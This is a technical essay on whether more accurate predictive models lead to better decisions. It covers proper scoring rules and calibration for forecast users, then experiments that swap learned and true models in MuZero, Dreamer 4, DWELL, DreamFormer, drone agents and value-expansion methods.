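Most pairs of sources, like A and B, cannot be ranked. One source ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every possible decision problem, and a single distinction that only the other source can make rules this out. For two states, Blackwell's test compares plots of each source's expected loss against the user's threshold. One source is more informative only if its curve never rises above the other's, and the curves for A and B cross at a threshold of 0.2. The curves for two separately trained world models will probably cross too, because each model is likely to distinguish some situations that the other does not.

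The ranking can also depend on what else a user knows. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that even when neither of two sources ranks above the other, one can rank higher once a user combines each with the same independent third source.

### A score is an average over users

A proper scoring rule still ranks A and B, by weighing some users' losses against others'. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scores and all simple choices between two actions. It represents each proper score for a yes-or-no event as a weighted sum of the losses of users at every threshold c from 0 to 1. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this representation back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

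The Brier score is a simple case. Double the growers' losses, so that a user loses 2c by acting when the event fails to happen and 2(1 − c) by not acting when it happens. Everyone with a threshold up to the forecast p acts. If the event fails to happen, these users have acted for nothing, and their losses add up to

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

If it happens, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act, and the losses add up to

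∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

In both cases the total is (p − y)², which is the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the same result. If losses are measured on the growers' original scale, the Brier score is twice the average loss of a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Other proper scores correspond to other populations. The logarithmic score, the usual likelihood measure, weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that this weighting puts more weight on decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1, so the logarithmic score can rank forecasts differently from the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) chooses weights to score AI agents' forecasts of their own success. Putting more weight on low thresholds penalises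 agents that report a high chance of success and then fail. A score with all its weight on thresholds below 0.2 would rank A above B.

A lower Brier score guarantees that users gain on average if their thresholds are evenly spread, but real users' thresholds may not be. If most users take minor precautions to guard against rare disasters, their thresholds cluster near 0, and a model with a lower Brier score could serve most of them worse.

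### Some user must gain

Write L_c(M) for the expected loss, on the growers' scale, of a user with threshold c who trusts model M. For an old model M and a new model M′, the representation gives

Brier(M) − Brier(M′) = 2 ∫₀¹ [L_c(M) − L_c(M′)] dc.

If M′ has the lower score, the left-hand side is positive, so the bracket must be positive for some thresholds. Users with those thresholds lose less with M′. This proves the existence claim for yes-or-no events. Here the planner is the rule "act if the forecast is at least c", and the task is a decision with the corresponding losses.

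The proof also shows that the average gain over all thresholds is half the improvement in the score, so at least one user gains at least that much. B's score is better than A's by 0.10, so some grower must save at least 0.05 of a crop per night. The grower with a threshold of 0.7 saves 0.10.

The argument works for any proper score with finite expected values if the weights in the integral are changed, but it fails for scores that are not proper. Suppose the chance of frost is 0.4 every night. A forecast of 0.4 has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a forecast of 0 has one of only 0.4. Switching from 0.4 to 0 therefore lowers the expected error, but it helps no one. Growers with thresholds below 0.4 stop protecting their trees even though they should still protect them, and the other growers make the same decisions as before.

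Even with a proper score, the proof applies only to the situations over which the score was averaged. A user who faces a different mix of situations may gain nothing from a forecast that scores better.

A more accurate forecast may also benefit no actual user. Suppose the new model differs from the old one only in forecasting a 0.95 chance of frost instead of 0.9 on nights when frost is certain. The only growers who benefit are those whose protection costs between 90 and 95 percent of the crop's value, and there may be no such growers.

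Finally, the proof covers only events with two outcomes, but a planner's model has to predict events with many. The proof extends to the usual Brier score for several outcomes because that score is the sum of a yes-or-no score for each outcome. If the sum falls, at least one of these scores has fallen, and the proof applies to users who care about that outcome. Not every proper score can be split this way. With more than two outcomes, two-action decisions are also a less reliable guide to other decisions. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) shows that with more than two states, one source can be at least as good as another in every two-action problem without being more informative in Blackwell's sense.

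### Forecasts for unknown users

A weather service does not know its users' thresholds, and the developer of a widely used world model is in much the same position. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what a forecaster can guarantee to a user whose aims are unknown. They measure how much worse off a user who trusts the forecasts is than one who always assumes the event's overall frequency, or base rate.

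A forecaster with a good Brier score can still leave a user worse off than relying on the base rate would. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80 percent of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of one half. A user bets on each event at 9-to-1 odds. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A user who relies on the base rate always bets that the event will happen and makes 0.4 per round on average, while one who trusts the forecaster makes only 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper score avoids this problem.

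Unlike A and B, this forecaster is overconfident, because the event happens 20 percent of the time after a forecast of 0. Calibrated forecasts can't do this harm. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when payoffs are between −1 and 1, a user's total loss relative to the base rate is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. This fits Good's theorem, because a calibrated forecast is information that a user can trust as stated.

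Full calibration is hard to achieve when outcomes can follow any pattern. Over T rounds, every forecasting method's total calibration error grows at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, *U-calibration*, which requires only that no user with bounded payoffs loses much relative to the base rate. They give a randomised method under which the worst user's expected total loss grows only as √T. Checking users with a single threshold is nearly enough to test for U-calibration, because no user loses more than twice as much as the worst single-threshold user.

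Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, set a stricter standard. They measure how much a user would gain from replacing each forecast with the event's actual frequency after that forecast. Suppose an event happens 20 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.4, and 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.6. The usual measure of calibration error is 0.2, but a user who acts only on probabilities above 0.5 loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts lead to the same actions. A user with a threshold of 0.3 loses by acting on forecasts of 0.4, when the actual frequency is only 0.2. Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* as the largest such loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1, and give a method for which the loss per round shrinks at a rate close to 1/√T over T rounds.

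Later work has improved these guarantees and found limits to them. A user with an easy problem may still do better by making separate forecasts than by using a method designed for everyone. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) largely removes this disadvantage with a single method whose total loss grows only as log T for users with smooth losses and roughly as √T for all others. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures that limit the harm to any user and that an evaluator can estimate from a small sample. But a forecaster may be able to improve its score on such a measure by misreporting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) cites a proof by Qiao and Zhao that no measure of sequential forecasts can both rule this out completely and bound the worst user's loss relative to the base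 rate.

None of these guarantees rules out the loss to the grower who switches from A to B. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and the guarantees compare a forecaster only with the base rate or with a corrected version of the same forecasts, not with another forecaster.

These guarantees also weaken as the number of possible outcomes grows. Frongillo and colleagues report that with K outcomes over T rounds, the best possible worst-case bound grows as √(KT), or √(K/T) per round. Leaving constants aside, the guarantee means little until the forecaster has made more forecasts than there are outcomes, and a model that predicts whole camera images will never make that many.

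## Does a more accurate model make MuZero play better?

DeepMind built MuZero in 2019 as the successor to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching with the exact rules of each game. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, and can also play Atari video games. Because all these games run in simulators, researchers can replace the learned model with a perfect one and see whether the same agent plays better.

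Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2023. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already describes search with a learned model as a historically important branch of the field that influenced later work on random environments, complex action spaces and learning from recorded data.

### How MuZero picks a move

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. In Go it receives the last eight board positions, and in Atari games the last 32 screens and actions. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a value and a *policy prior*, which gives each action a probability before any search. In symbols,

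s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

MuZero explores possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search, which applies g repeatedly. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows actions the search has already tried until it reaches one it hasn't. It then uses g to predict the reward and the new hidden state, and f to estimate that state's value. Finally, it updates the average value of every action along the path.

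At each state on the way down, the simulation takes the action a with the highest score

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the action's average value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is its policy prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions from that state. The constant c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has made 49 visits to actions from a state but has never tried one with a prior of 0.01. That action has a Q of 0 and a score of only 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09, so the search will keep passing it over as long as another action looks moderately good. With a prior of 0.2, its score would be 1.75, and the search would have tried it much earlier. The policy prior therefore largely determines which actions the planner simulates with its model.

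After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried each one. To train, it takes stretches of past games and runs the model for five steps along the actions it took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the policy prior with the search's visit counts, and the predicted value with the game's outcome (in Atari, with the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows). The training loss is the sum of these three errors over all steps, plus a small penalty on large network weights.

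MuZero's loss never compares a prediction with the next screen or board. Inside the search, MuZero has no list of legal moves and relies on having learned to assign almost no prior probability to moves that never occur in its games. A bad model can lead the search to a bad move, and the policy prior then learns to imitate that search.

### What accuracy means without observations

MuZero's model needs a different standard of accuracy, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Define

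T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

which is the expected reward for one step of π from state s, plus the discounted v of the state where that step ends. A model is *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same T_π v as the real environment for every pair. The more policies and functions one includes, the fewer models pass. If both sets include everything, only a perfect model does.

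*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes a looser standard, which requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value. Many imperfect models meet this standard even for the set of all policies, because features that don't affect reward can behave in any way. The paper proves that the best policy in any such model is also a best policy in reality.

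The robot beside the wet floor shows how wrong such a model can be in other respects. On the straight route, the robot really gets stuck half the time. Suppose a model predicts that it always arrives but collects a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The straight route is then worth 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.365 in the model, exactly as in reality, so a planner will correctly choose the detour. But the model gives getting stuck a probability of zero, so it would get the worst possible likelihood score. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it has to handle chance in some way like this.

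This freedom matters most when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, some for likelihood and others for value equivalence. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

However, the guarantee of an optimal policy requires the model to give correct values for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single policy can break the guarantee, if that policy is the only optimal one. They also show that a version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of value error. But MuZero trains on the action sequences it has played, and it may never have tried the policy it needs to discover.

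### The first comparisons, in Go and Atari

In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained AlphaZero and MuZero with increasing search time. Both had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move. Even at 10 seconds, MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, although MuZero's model had trained on only five steps at a time. If the learned model's errors had accumulated in these much larger searches, MuZero should have fallen behind.

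This is good evidence that the learned model was accurate enough for Go, but it doesn't isolate the model's effect. AlphaZero and MuZero were separate agents with different networks, and MuZero was slightly stronger at the end of training. Better evaluation of positions could have made up for a less accurate model. MuZero also practised extensively in a small, fixed world, training on about two billion positions, counting repeats.

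In Atari, by contrast, MuZero's average score over 57 games rose until the search reached about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and eventually fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. But they also found that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Perhaps the prior already captured most of what search could add, so no model would have helped much. An experiment that uses only the learned model can't distinguish between these explanations.

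### Putting the true model into the same search

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) took trained MuZero agents for seven tasks and had them search with either the learned model or the real simulator. The tasks included two Atari games, three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Reward increased significantly with the number of search simulations in only two of the seven tasks when agents used the learned model, compared with six when they used the simulator.

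The gains were mostly small. Search with the simulator beat the ordinary agents by a median of about 2 percentage points, while a very large search of 625 simulations with the learned model scored 4.7 points below them. But in Ms. Pac-Man, the simulator more than doubled the score at 625 simulations. Part of this gain may come from the simulator tracking when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent cannot see on the screen.

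In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that swapping in the true model made a much bigger difference. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, though their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. To make the result depend on the model, they removed the value network from the search and ended each simulation with a run of random actions inside the model. They compared the learned model with the true one, each with and without the policy prior.

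Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but needed more simulations than search with the true model and never performed as well. With the prior, search with the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true model did, and brought no improvement in Breakout. Search with the true model also depended less on the prior. As the number of simulations grew, it quickly came to perform as well without the prior as with it, while with the learned model the gap persisted.

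Because the search stayed the same, the model's accuracy must account for the difference. This is about as direct as evidence for the average claim gets, but the effect is probably not the same size in MuZero as people normally run it. In Lunar Lander, the search could look up to 128 steps ahead in a model trained on 10-step sequences. The ordinary MuZero search stops much earlier and estimates the remaining return with the value network.

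Developers usually make smaller improvements than switching to a perfect model, and another experiment by Hamrick and colleagues tested one. In five tasks, they trained MuZero to predict observations in addition to rewards, values and policies. The resulting models were slightly more accurate, and in four of the five tasks the agents began to improve sooner. The agents' final performance hardly changed. The one clear exception was a restricted agent for Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a double pendulum upright. That agent earned some reward with the extra training and none without it. Lu and colleagues found a similarly weak link between accuracy and performance in visual models.

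### The policy prior as a guard against errors

To find out why the learned model needed so much guidance, He and colleagues measured its errors directly. They compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the environment produced.

Predictions for the agent's own policy were almost perfect a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training (10 steps, or 5 in Breakout). So the models were not value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. He and colleagues then ranked all short action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and at every stage of training they examined.

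They also saved each agent at several points in training and used its earlier models to evaluate its later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the later, better policies would perform. This limits how much planning can improve on an agent's current policy, because if the model doesn't predict higher rewards for a better policy, searching longer won't find it. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

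The policy prior reduces the harm from model errors by keeping the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model is most reliable. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that simulated paths had smaller value errors with the prior than without it. But the prior also steers the search away from good plans that the agent has never tried. With a more accurate model, the search could stray further from the agent's usual actions without larger errors.

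But a better model alone may not be enough. Hamrick et al. replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. In Sokoban, which has only five actions, searching one move ahead with the simulator gave much worse results than following the policy prior with no search. The value network was probably at fault, because it had rarely been trained on the positions that unusual actions lead to. He et al. had removed that network from their search, which may explain why the true model worked so well without guidance there.

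The same problem limits how much an accurate model helps in unfamiliar settings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Ms. Pac-Man and tested them in new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Replacing the learned model with the simulator brought larger gains, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and scores didn't begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. These agents still scored far below agents trained on the new kind of maze, because their priors and value networks had not learned to play there.

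### Search during training

All the swaps described so far took place after training, when the model had already made much of its contribution to MuZero's play. Hamrick and colleagues measured this contribution by training versions of MuZero that used the full search for only some purposes. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is that of full MuZero. None of the versions shown used search when tested.

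| Task | Search only to compute training targets | Search only to choose moves in training | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Go (9×9 board) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Median of eight tasks | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that looked only one step ahead in training and then played without search had a median score of 46.7. Searching during training therefore added more than 40 points, and searching during testing added about 10 more. The finished agents depended heavily on search only in Acrobot and Go.

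Swapping in a better model after training can therefore miss most of what that model would contribute. An agent that trained with a perfect model from the start would learn from better targets and better games. AlphaZero is the closest example, since it had the exact rules throughout its training, and it ended up no stronger than MuZero in Go, chess or shogi. With that much practice, having to learn the rules seems not to have made MuZero any weaker. It would probably weaken an agent with less data more, but the comparison with AlphaZero cannot show by how much.

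MuZero may also train reasonably well without accurate long-range predictions. Hamrick and colleagues found that agents still learned reasonably well when the search in training went only two steps deep, even in Go and Sokoban. Such a search uses only short-range predictions, which He and colleagues found to be the most accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding better plans. If so, a model that stays accurate over long horizons would add little in many of these games. It would help more in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, where deeper search during training produced better players.

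## Does a more accurate model make Dreamer agents behave better?

Dreamer uses its model's predictions only in training, whereas MuZero searches before every move. Errors in Dreamer's predictions therefore affect its behaviour only through what the policy learned from them.

### Practice inside the model

As Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis explain in *Flying on Imagination* (2026), the third version of Dreamer summarises its situation in a latent state with two parts. The memory h carries over what happened earlier, and z describes the present moment. Three networks produce them:

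hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)
ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

After each action a, f updates the memory. The encoder q then infers z from the memory and the new observation o, while the predictor p predicts z from the memory alone. Other networks reconstruct the observation and predict the reward from the latent state. Training on recorded experience reduces the errors in these reconstructions and reward predictions, and brings p's predictions of z closer to the values q infers.

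A good predictor lets the agent practise without observations. Imagination starts from the latent state of a real moment. An actor network, which is the policy, chooses an action, f updates the memory, p supplies the next z, and the reward network scores the step. This repeats for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the return from each imagined state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher returns. The critic's training target is

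Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's own estimate and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on imagined rewards instead. Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *DreamFormer*, use γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95 for a robot agent of this kind. A reward imagined 30 steps ahead then enters the target with a weight of only (γλ)³⁰, or about 0.18. Errors in distant predictions count for less as a result, although they can still distort the critic's estimates.

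Suppose the robot beside the wet floor has a model that puts the chance of getting stuck at 10 percent. Most imagined drives across the patch succeed, so the actor learns to go straight, and the robot does no search when it acts that could correct this habit. Dreamer usually alternates imagination with real experience, so the robot would get stuck, record the failure and improve its model. An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct its model this way.

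The actor in a finished Dreamer agent needs only f and q to process real observations, so researchers cannot test a better predictor by swapping it in, the way they did with MuZero. They have to train the policy again inside the new model.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4, published in September 2025, learned entirely from 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid players. Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model to predict compressed video frames from past frames and actions. They then trained the same network to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log. Finally, they trained the policy in imagination from recorded starting points, keeping the world model fixed and penalising behaviour that strayed far from the players'.

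In the second stage, half the data came from sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues did not train the dynamics on these sequences, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often.

The world model is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from noise and removing the noise over several passes. Hafner and colleagues began with a standard design and changed it step by step, training each version for 48 hours. They scored the versions by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, with lower scores being better. Each row below adds one or more changes to the row before it.

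| Design | FVD | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 64 passes per frame | 306 | 0.8 |
| Only 4 passes per frame | 875 | 9.1 |
| Training for large steps between passes | 329 | 9.1 |
| Predicting clean frames and measuring the error on them | 151 | 9.1 |
| More weight on less noisy examples | 102 | 9.1 |
| Mixing short and long training clips | 80 | 9.1 |
| Looking back in time in only every fourth layer | 70 | 18.9 |
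| Several cheaper forms of attention | 91 | 28.9 |
| 128 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 66 | 25.7 |
| 256 tokens per frame | 57 | 21.4 |

The final model generates much more realistic video than the first and runs about 27 times as fast. Hafner and colleagues then tested agents in 1,000 hour-long games. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item. Three agents only copied the players' actions. One of these learned from scratch, one started from Gemma 3 (a pretrained vision-language model), and one from Dreamer 4's world model. The full Dreamer 4 also trained in imagination.

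| Item | Copying, from scratch | Copying, from Gemma 3 | Copying, from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Hafner and colleagues present a better model and a capable agent, but they do not measure how the agent's success changes as the model improves. They do not report training an agent inside any of the earlier model designs. Doing so would have taken a lot of computing, since they trained their models on 256 to 1,024 specialised processors.

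FVD is also a poor measure of predictive accuracy. The test videos were generated without any starting footage, so there was no real future to compare them with. A model could score well by producing convincing Minecraft footage while ignoring the agent's actions, but a policy trained in that model could learn nothing about the effects of its actions.

In another test, which is closer to what a planner needs, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, by playing inside the world model. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of an earlier model, Oasis, which kept generating structures that the player hadn't built. Training agents inside both models would have directly tested the claim about averages, but the comparison used only human players.

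The world model did help the agents in two ways. Training the copying agent from the world model instead of from scratch raised its success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, before any practice in imagination. Learning to predict video had evidently given the network a useful representation of the game. More data may also have contributed, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch learned only from the part relevant to the tasks. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29 percent. It added almost nothing for stone pickaxes, which the copying agent already obtained in 89 percent of games, but it accounts for all seven games that ended with a diamond.

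A more accurate world model could help a Dreamer agent by giving it better representations, more useful imagined practice, or both. Larger video models usually predict more accurately and also learn better representations, so an agent built on one might improve even if its imagined practice were no more useful than before.

The agent also succeeded with a model that was far from accurate over long periods. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and its predictions sometimes change the contents of the inventory, while successful games took about 21 minutes on average to reach a diamond. This worked partly because Hafner and colleagues gave the agent the order of the subtasks, from mining logs to making an iron pickaxe, so the policy only had to learn how to complete each one.

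### Which details matter

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, an agent that trains inside a diffusion model, and claimed in its subtitle that "Visual Details Matter in Atari". They could matter because in many Atari games, the ball or bullet the agent must react to covers only a few pixels. A model that leaves out this object can still have a low average error over the whole image, but an agent trained in it cannot learn when to move. Hafner and colleagues say that DIAMOND also learned to simulate one level of the shooting game Counter-Strike, but predicted accurately only over short periods.

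Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* that a model doesn't need to generate images. Their agent, DWELL, predicts only latent states. It achieved the best overall results among the trained agents they compared, and in four environments it used 38 to 58 percent less computing time than an agent whose model generated images. A latent model can leave out irrelevant details, such as wallpaper, as long as it keeps those the task depends on, such as a ball. Li and colleagues suspect that their model loses details that matter when a robot arm handles objects.

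### Changing the model and retraining the agent

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the world model stops improving. DWELL uses a single pretrained vision-language network as both world model and policy, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. It alternates between acting in the environment, updating the world model on the new experience, and training the policy in imagination. In one version, they froze the world model after its initial training and continued to train the policy. This agent kept up with the full version at first, but its success rate soon levelled off in both Sokoban and FrozenLake (a game of crossing ice without falling into holes), while the full version continued to improve.

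Li and colleagues attribute this to a change in the query distribution, because the improving policy reaches situations that the frozen model never learned to predict. Janner and colleagues' error bounds describe the same problem, and the timing is consistent with this explanation, since the early policy was still close to the model's training data. However, the comparison measures success rather than prediction error. Freezing the world model also froze the encoder that turns images into the policy's input, so the agent may have levelled off partly because it could not perceive new situations properly.

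Li and colleagues also removed the part of the training loss that makes predicted states match the states inferred from later observations. Success fell much further than when they removed the part that ties latent states to the features of a pretrained image encoder. This suggests that learning to predict consequences matters beyond providing a good visual representation. But the comparison removed most of the training in prediction, and a small improvement to a working predictor could matter much less.

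The value of imagination also varied by task. DWELL solved 53 percent of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 29 percent for PPO, a standard method that learns from real experience alone. But in a navigation task, DWELL succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GRPO, another method without a world model. Li and colleagues suggest that the current camera image often shows the agent where to go, so predicting future states adds little.

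Kotb and colleagues changed several parts of DreamFormer, which controls a simulated robot arm as it carries out chains of five instructions. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain before the first failure. The world model learns from recordings of people operating the arm freely, then stays fixed while the policy trains in imagination. The policy earns rewards for reaching latent states similar to those of a human expert.

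| Version | Average instructions completed |
|---|---|
| No image shifts when training the world model | 2.15 |
| Small image shifts | 2.44 |
| Larger image shifts (the final version) | 2.52 |
| Small shifts, simpler image encoder | 2.32 |
| Small shifts, smaller latent state | 2.02 |
| Small shifts, policy copies the expert's actions | 1.70 |

The image shifts, which move all the frames of a training sequence by the same few pixels, give the cleanest comparison because Kotb and colleagues used them only to train the world model. Changing only the model therefore raised the agent's score by 17 percent. They judged the accuracy of the model's predictions only by looking at examples of predicted video, so it is unclear whether the predictions became more accurate. The shifts may have helped mainly by making the encoder less sensitive to the camera's position.

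The result for the smaller latent state is harder to interpret because that version also lacked two training techniques that Kotb and colleagues had introduced for the larger state. The reward also compares latent states, so changing the latent state changes what the policy is trying to achieve. The largest drop came from changing how the policy learned without changing the world model.

Zanatta and colleagues come closest to measuring both accuracy and behaviour. They trained four Dreamer models to fly a four-rotor drone past obstacles using a depth camera. Each model trained in a different set of simulated rooms. The table shows the error in each model's imagined depth images in fully random rooms, its policy's success rate in the same rooms, and that policy's success rate in a new setting with ten obstacles instead of five.

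| Training rooms | Imagination error | Success, random rooms | Success, ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 3.07 | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 3.56 | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Random layouts, evenly spread | 2.50 | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Fully random layouts | 1.47 | 88.0% | 67.0% |

In the random rooms, the model with the largest error produced as good a policy as the model with the smallest error. With ten obstacles, the two most accurate models produced better policies than the other two, but the most accurate model did not produce the best one. Each success rate comes from 200 flights of a single trained policy, so the five-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

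This doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy either. Zanatta and colleagues measured these errors before training the policies, and the models kept changing during that training. Each policy also trained in the same kind of rooms as its model, so the agent from the single-layout room had a model and a policy that were both trained on too little variety. When the drone flew in a real L-shaped corridor, that agent crashed or otherwise failed in all three trials, while the others succeeded every time.

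Zanatta and colleagues chose each model's settings, such as network size, by how well the model reconstructed held-out observations. Some settings changed the reconstruction loss by 35 to 50 percent. But they trained policies only with the models they chose, so we can't tell from the study whether choosing models this way leads to better flying.

In one of their demonstrations, the agent did depend on predictions while acting. During a real flight of 24.7 metres, they repeatedly cut off the drone's sensors for five seconds at a time, leaving the policy to act on imagined observations. The drone still reached its goal. The error in the imagined images grew during each interval and fell again when the sensors returned. In this unusual use of Dreamer, the model's accuracy limits how long the drone can safely fly without its sensors.

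### Training with a perfect model

If prediction errors are what hold an agent back, an agent trained with a perfect model should do much better. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator throughout training. Earlier experiments had done the same for MuZero's search.

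They studied value expansion, which uses a model to improve estimates of the return. A critic can learn from one real step by adding the reward to its own estimate of what follows. Value expansion replaces part of that estimate with H steps of predicted rewards. In simplified form, the estimated return is

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H),

where V is the critic's estimate for the last state. An agent can use Q as a target for training the critic, which is called critic expansion, or as a guide for improving the policy, which is called actor expansion. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, an extended version of the study, classify Dreamer as doing both.

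The 2023 study covered five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a two-legged body walk, with horizons of up to 30 steps. Agents with the perfect model learned only slightly faster than agents with the learned one, and in most tasks the difference was barely visible. Lengthening the horizon helped up to about five steps. Beyond that, performance levelled off or fell, even with the perfect model, which has no errors to accumulate. With actor expansion, long horizons often made learning unstable, and most agents found no good policy.

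The 2024 version combined the results across tasks. Critic expansion with the perfect model raised the best performance by at most about 20 percent over an agent that used no model, and the other combinations brought no significant gain. With actor expansion, the learned model did slightly better on average than the perfect one. Retrace, an algorithm that applies the same idea to stored real experience and needs no model, performed about as well as value expansion with a learned model. Palenicek and colleagues conclude that something other than model accuracy limits these agents. In the earlier study, they had also ruled out one possible cause, the greater randomness of long-horizon estimates.

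This is strong evidence against the strong claim, and it shows that greater accuracy can stop helping early. But it covers only agents with simple bodies and known states, whose learned models were already good enough for those tasks, and Palenicek and colleagues say that poor models can still do harm. Their agents also gathered new real experience throughout training and used the model only to refine estimates for states they had visited. Dreamer also trains its actor and critic on imagined states, so its model supplies additional experience. Palenicek and colleagues excluded methods that use a model to generate extra training data, because such methods can obviously benefit without limit from a perfect model.

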